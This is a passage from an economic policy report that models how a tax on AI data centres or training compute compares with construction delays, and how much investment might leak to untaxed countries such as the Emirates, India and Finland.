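| Loss of state tax incentives | $338 million | 7 months |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million | 10 months |
| Tax of $1,000 | $790 million | 18 months |

The tax rows are rough estimates. Deducting the charge from corporate income tax would reduce the cost by about a fifth, while counting the charge's effect on the site's value after year twelve would raise the cost by nearly half. The rows also apply the charge to every chip. If it applied only to research and training, and these took up 17 percent of the site's time, the $1,000 rate would be equivalent to a delay of about three months. For a site used only for training, it would still be equivalent to the full 18 months.

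The American lead over other locations is small by comparison. In the model the United States ranks second, after the Emirates, and a one-year delay drops it behind Finland, Canada and India too. A tax of about $700 per H100e would cost as much as that delay. If Finland and Canada charged the same tax, India would gain but they would not. India has also promised data centres a twenty-year tax holiday that could be worth more than $500 million to a site of this size, although American owners would still owe some tax at home.

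The Emirates' advantage depends on the war. Before the war, a site there was worth 3.5 percent more than an American one. With a six-month delay, war insurance and higher construction costs, it is worth 1.7 percent less, and a tax of a little over $200 would put the Emirates ahead again. In the model's prolonged-war scenario, the site is worth 7.8 percent less, and the tax would have to be nearly $1,000.

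A tax equal to the full expected harm could be far larger than any of these. In this report's first example, a training run caused $1 billion of expected harm. If that run were the size of Grok 4's (145,000 H100e for 100 days), the tax would be about $25,000 per H100e a year. A 100-megawatt site used only for such training would owe $2.4 billion a year, more than it earns. Its owner would keep the American site for untaxed work and train abroad, however long the foreign site took to build.

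American policy already reflects some concern about driving data centres away. In January 2026 the government imposed a 25 percent duty on some advanced chips but exempted imports for American data centres. Because of this exemption, $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country in the first half of the year almost entirely free of the duty, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). By August the exemption was under discussion.

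### How quickly untaxed supply could respond

Untaxed supply should respond more strongly once outsiders have had time to build, which takes about two years or more, judging by the model. The elasticity of this supply is *h* in the leakage formula. A site takes between 22 months (the Emirates) and 42 months (Germany) to go from approval to first operation, and another year to reach full capacity. Until then, outsiders could add new chips mainly at sites they were already building.

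After that, small price differences could move a lot of investment. In the model, a 5 percent rise in revenue raises a site's value by 8.5 percent, so a revenue rise of just over 3 percent makes up for a year's delay. In the earlier example, where the coalition cuts its supply by 100 units, the price of compute rises by about 8 percent, which would compensate an untaxed site for opening more than two years later than an American one. A long-run elasticity well above 1 is therefore plausible.

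The model can't give the number, though, because it estimates how profitable one site would be, not how many sites a country could power or fill with chips. The Emirates came first in its ranking but have less than 2 percent of the world's compute. Licences, security and access to large amounts of power have evidently mattered more than a few percentage points of profit.

A chip shortage may limit the growth of compute outside the coalition less than expected. Europe 2031 argues that hosting more compute in Europe would not increase the world total, because factories already make nearly as many chips as they can. The same reasoning applies to a tax on data centres. If an American company cancels a site in Virginia, its chips become available to a buyer in Johor, and only export licensing could block the sale. If the sale goes through, the untaxed stock grows by as much as the taxed stock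 shrinks. A tax on training alone would free fewer chips, since American owners could keep theirs and use them to run models for customers.

The delay in construction could also mislead officials. Suppose an American tax starts at 72 percent coverage and the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. For two years the United States still receives 78 percent of new chips, because companies chose those sites before the tax, and coverage rises to 77 percent. Then the foreign sites open and the American share of new chips drops to 60 percent. Coverage falls to 67 percent in the third year and 63 percent in the fourth. Officials who judged the tax by installed chips after two years would wrongly conclude that it had not led companies to build elsewhere.
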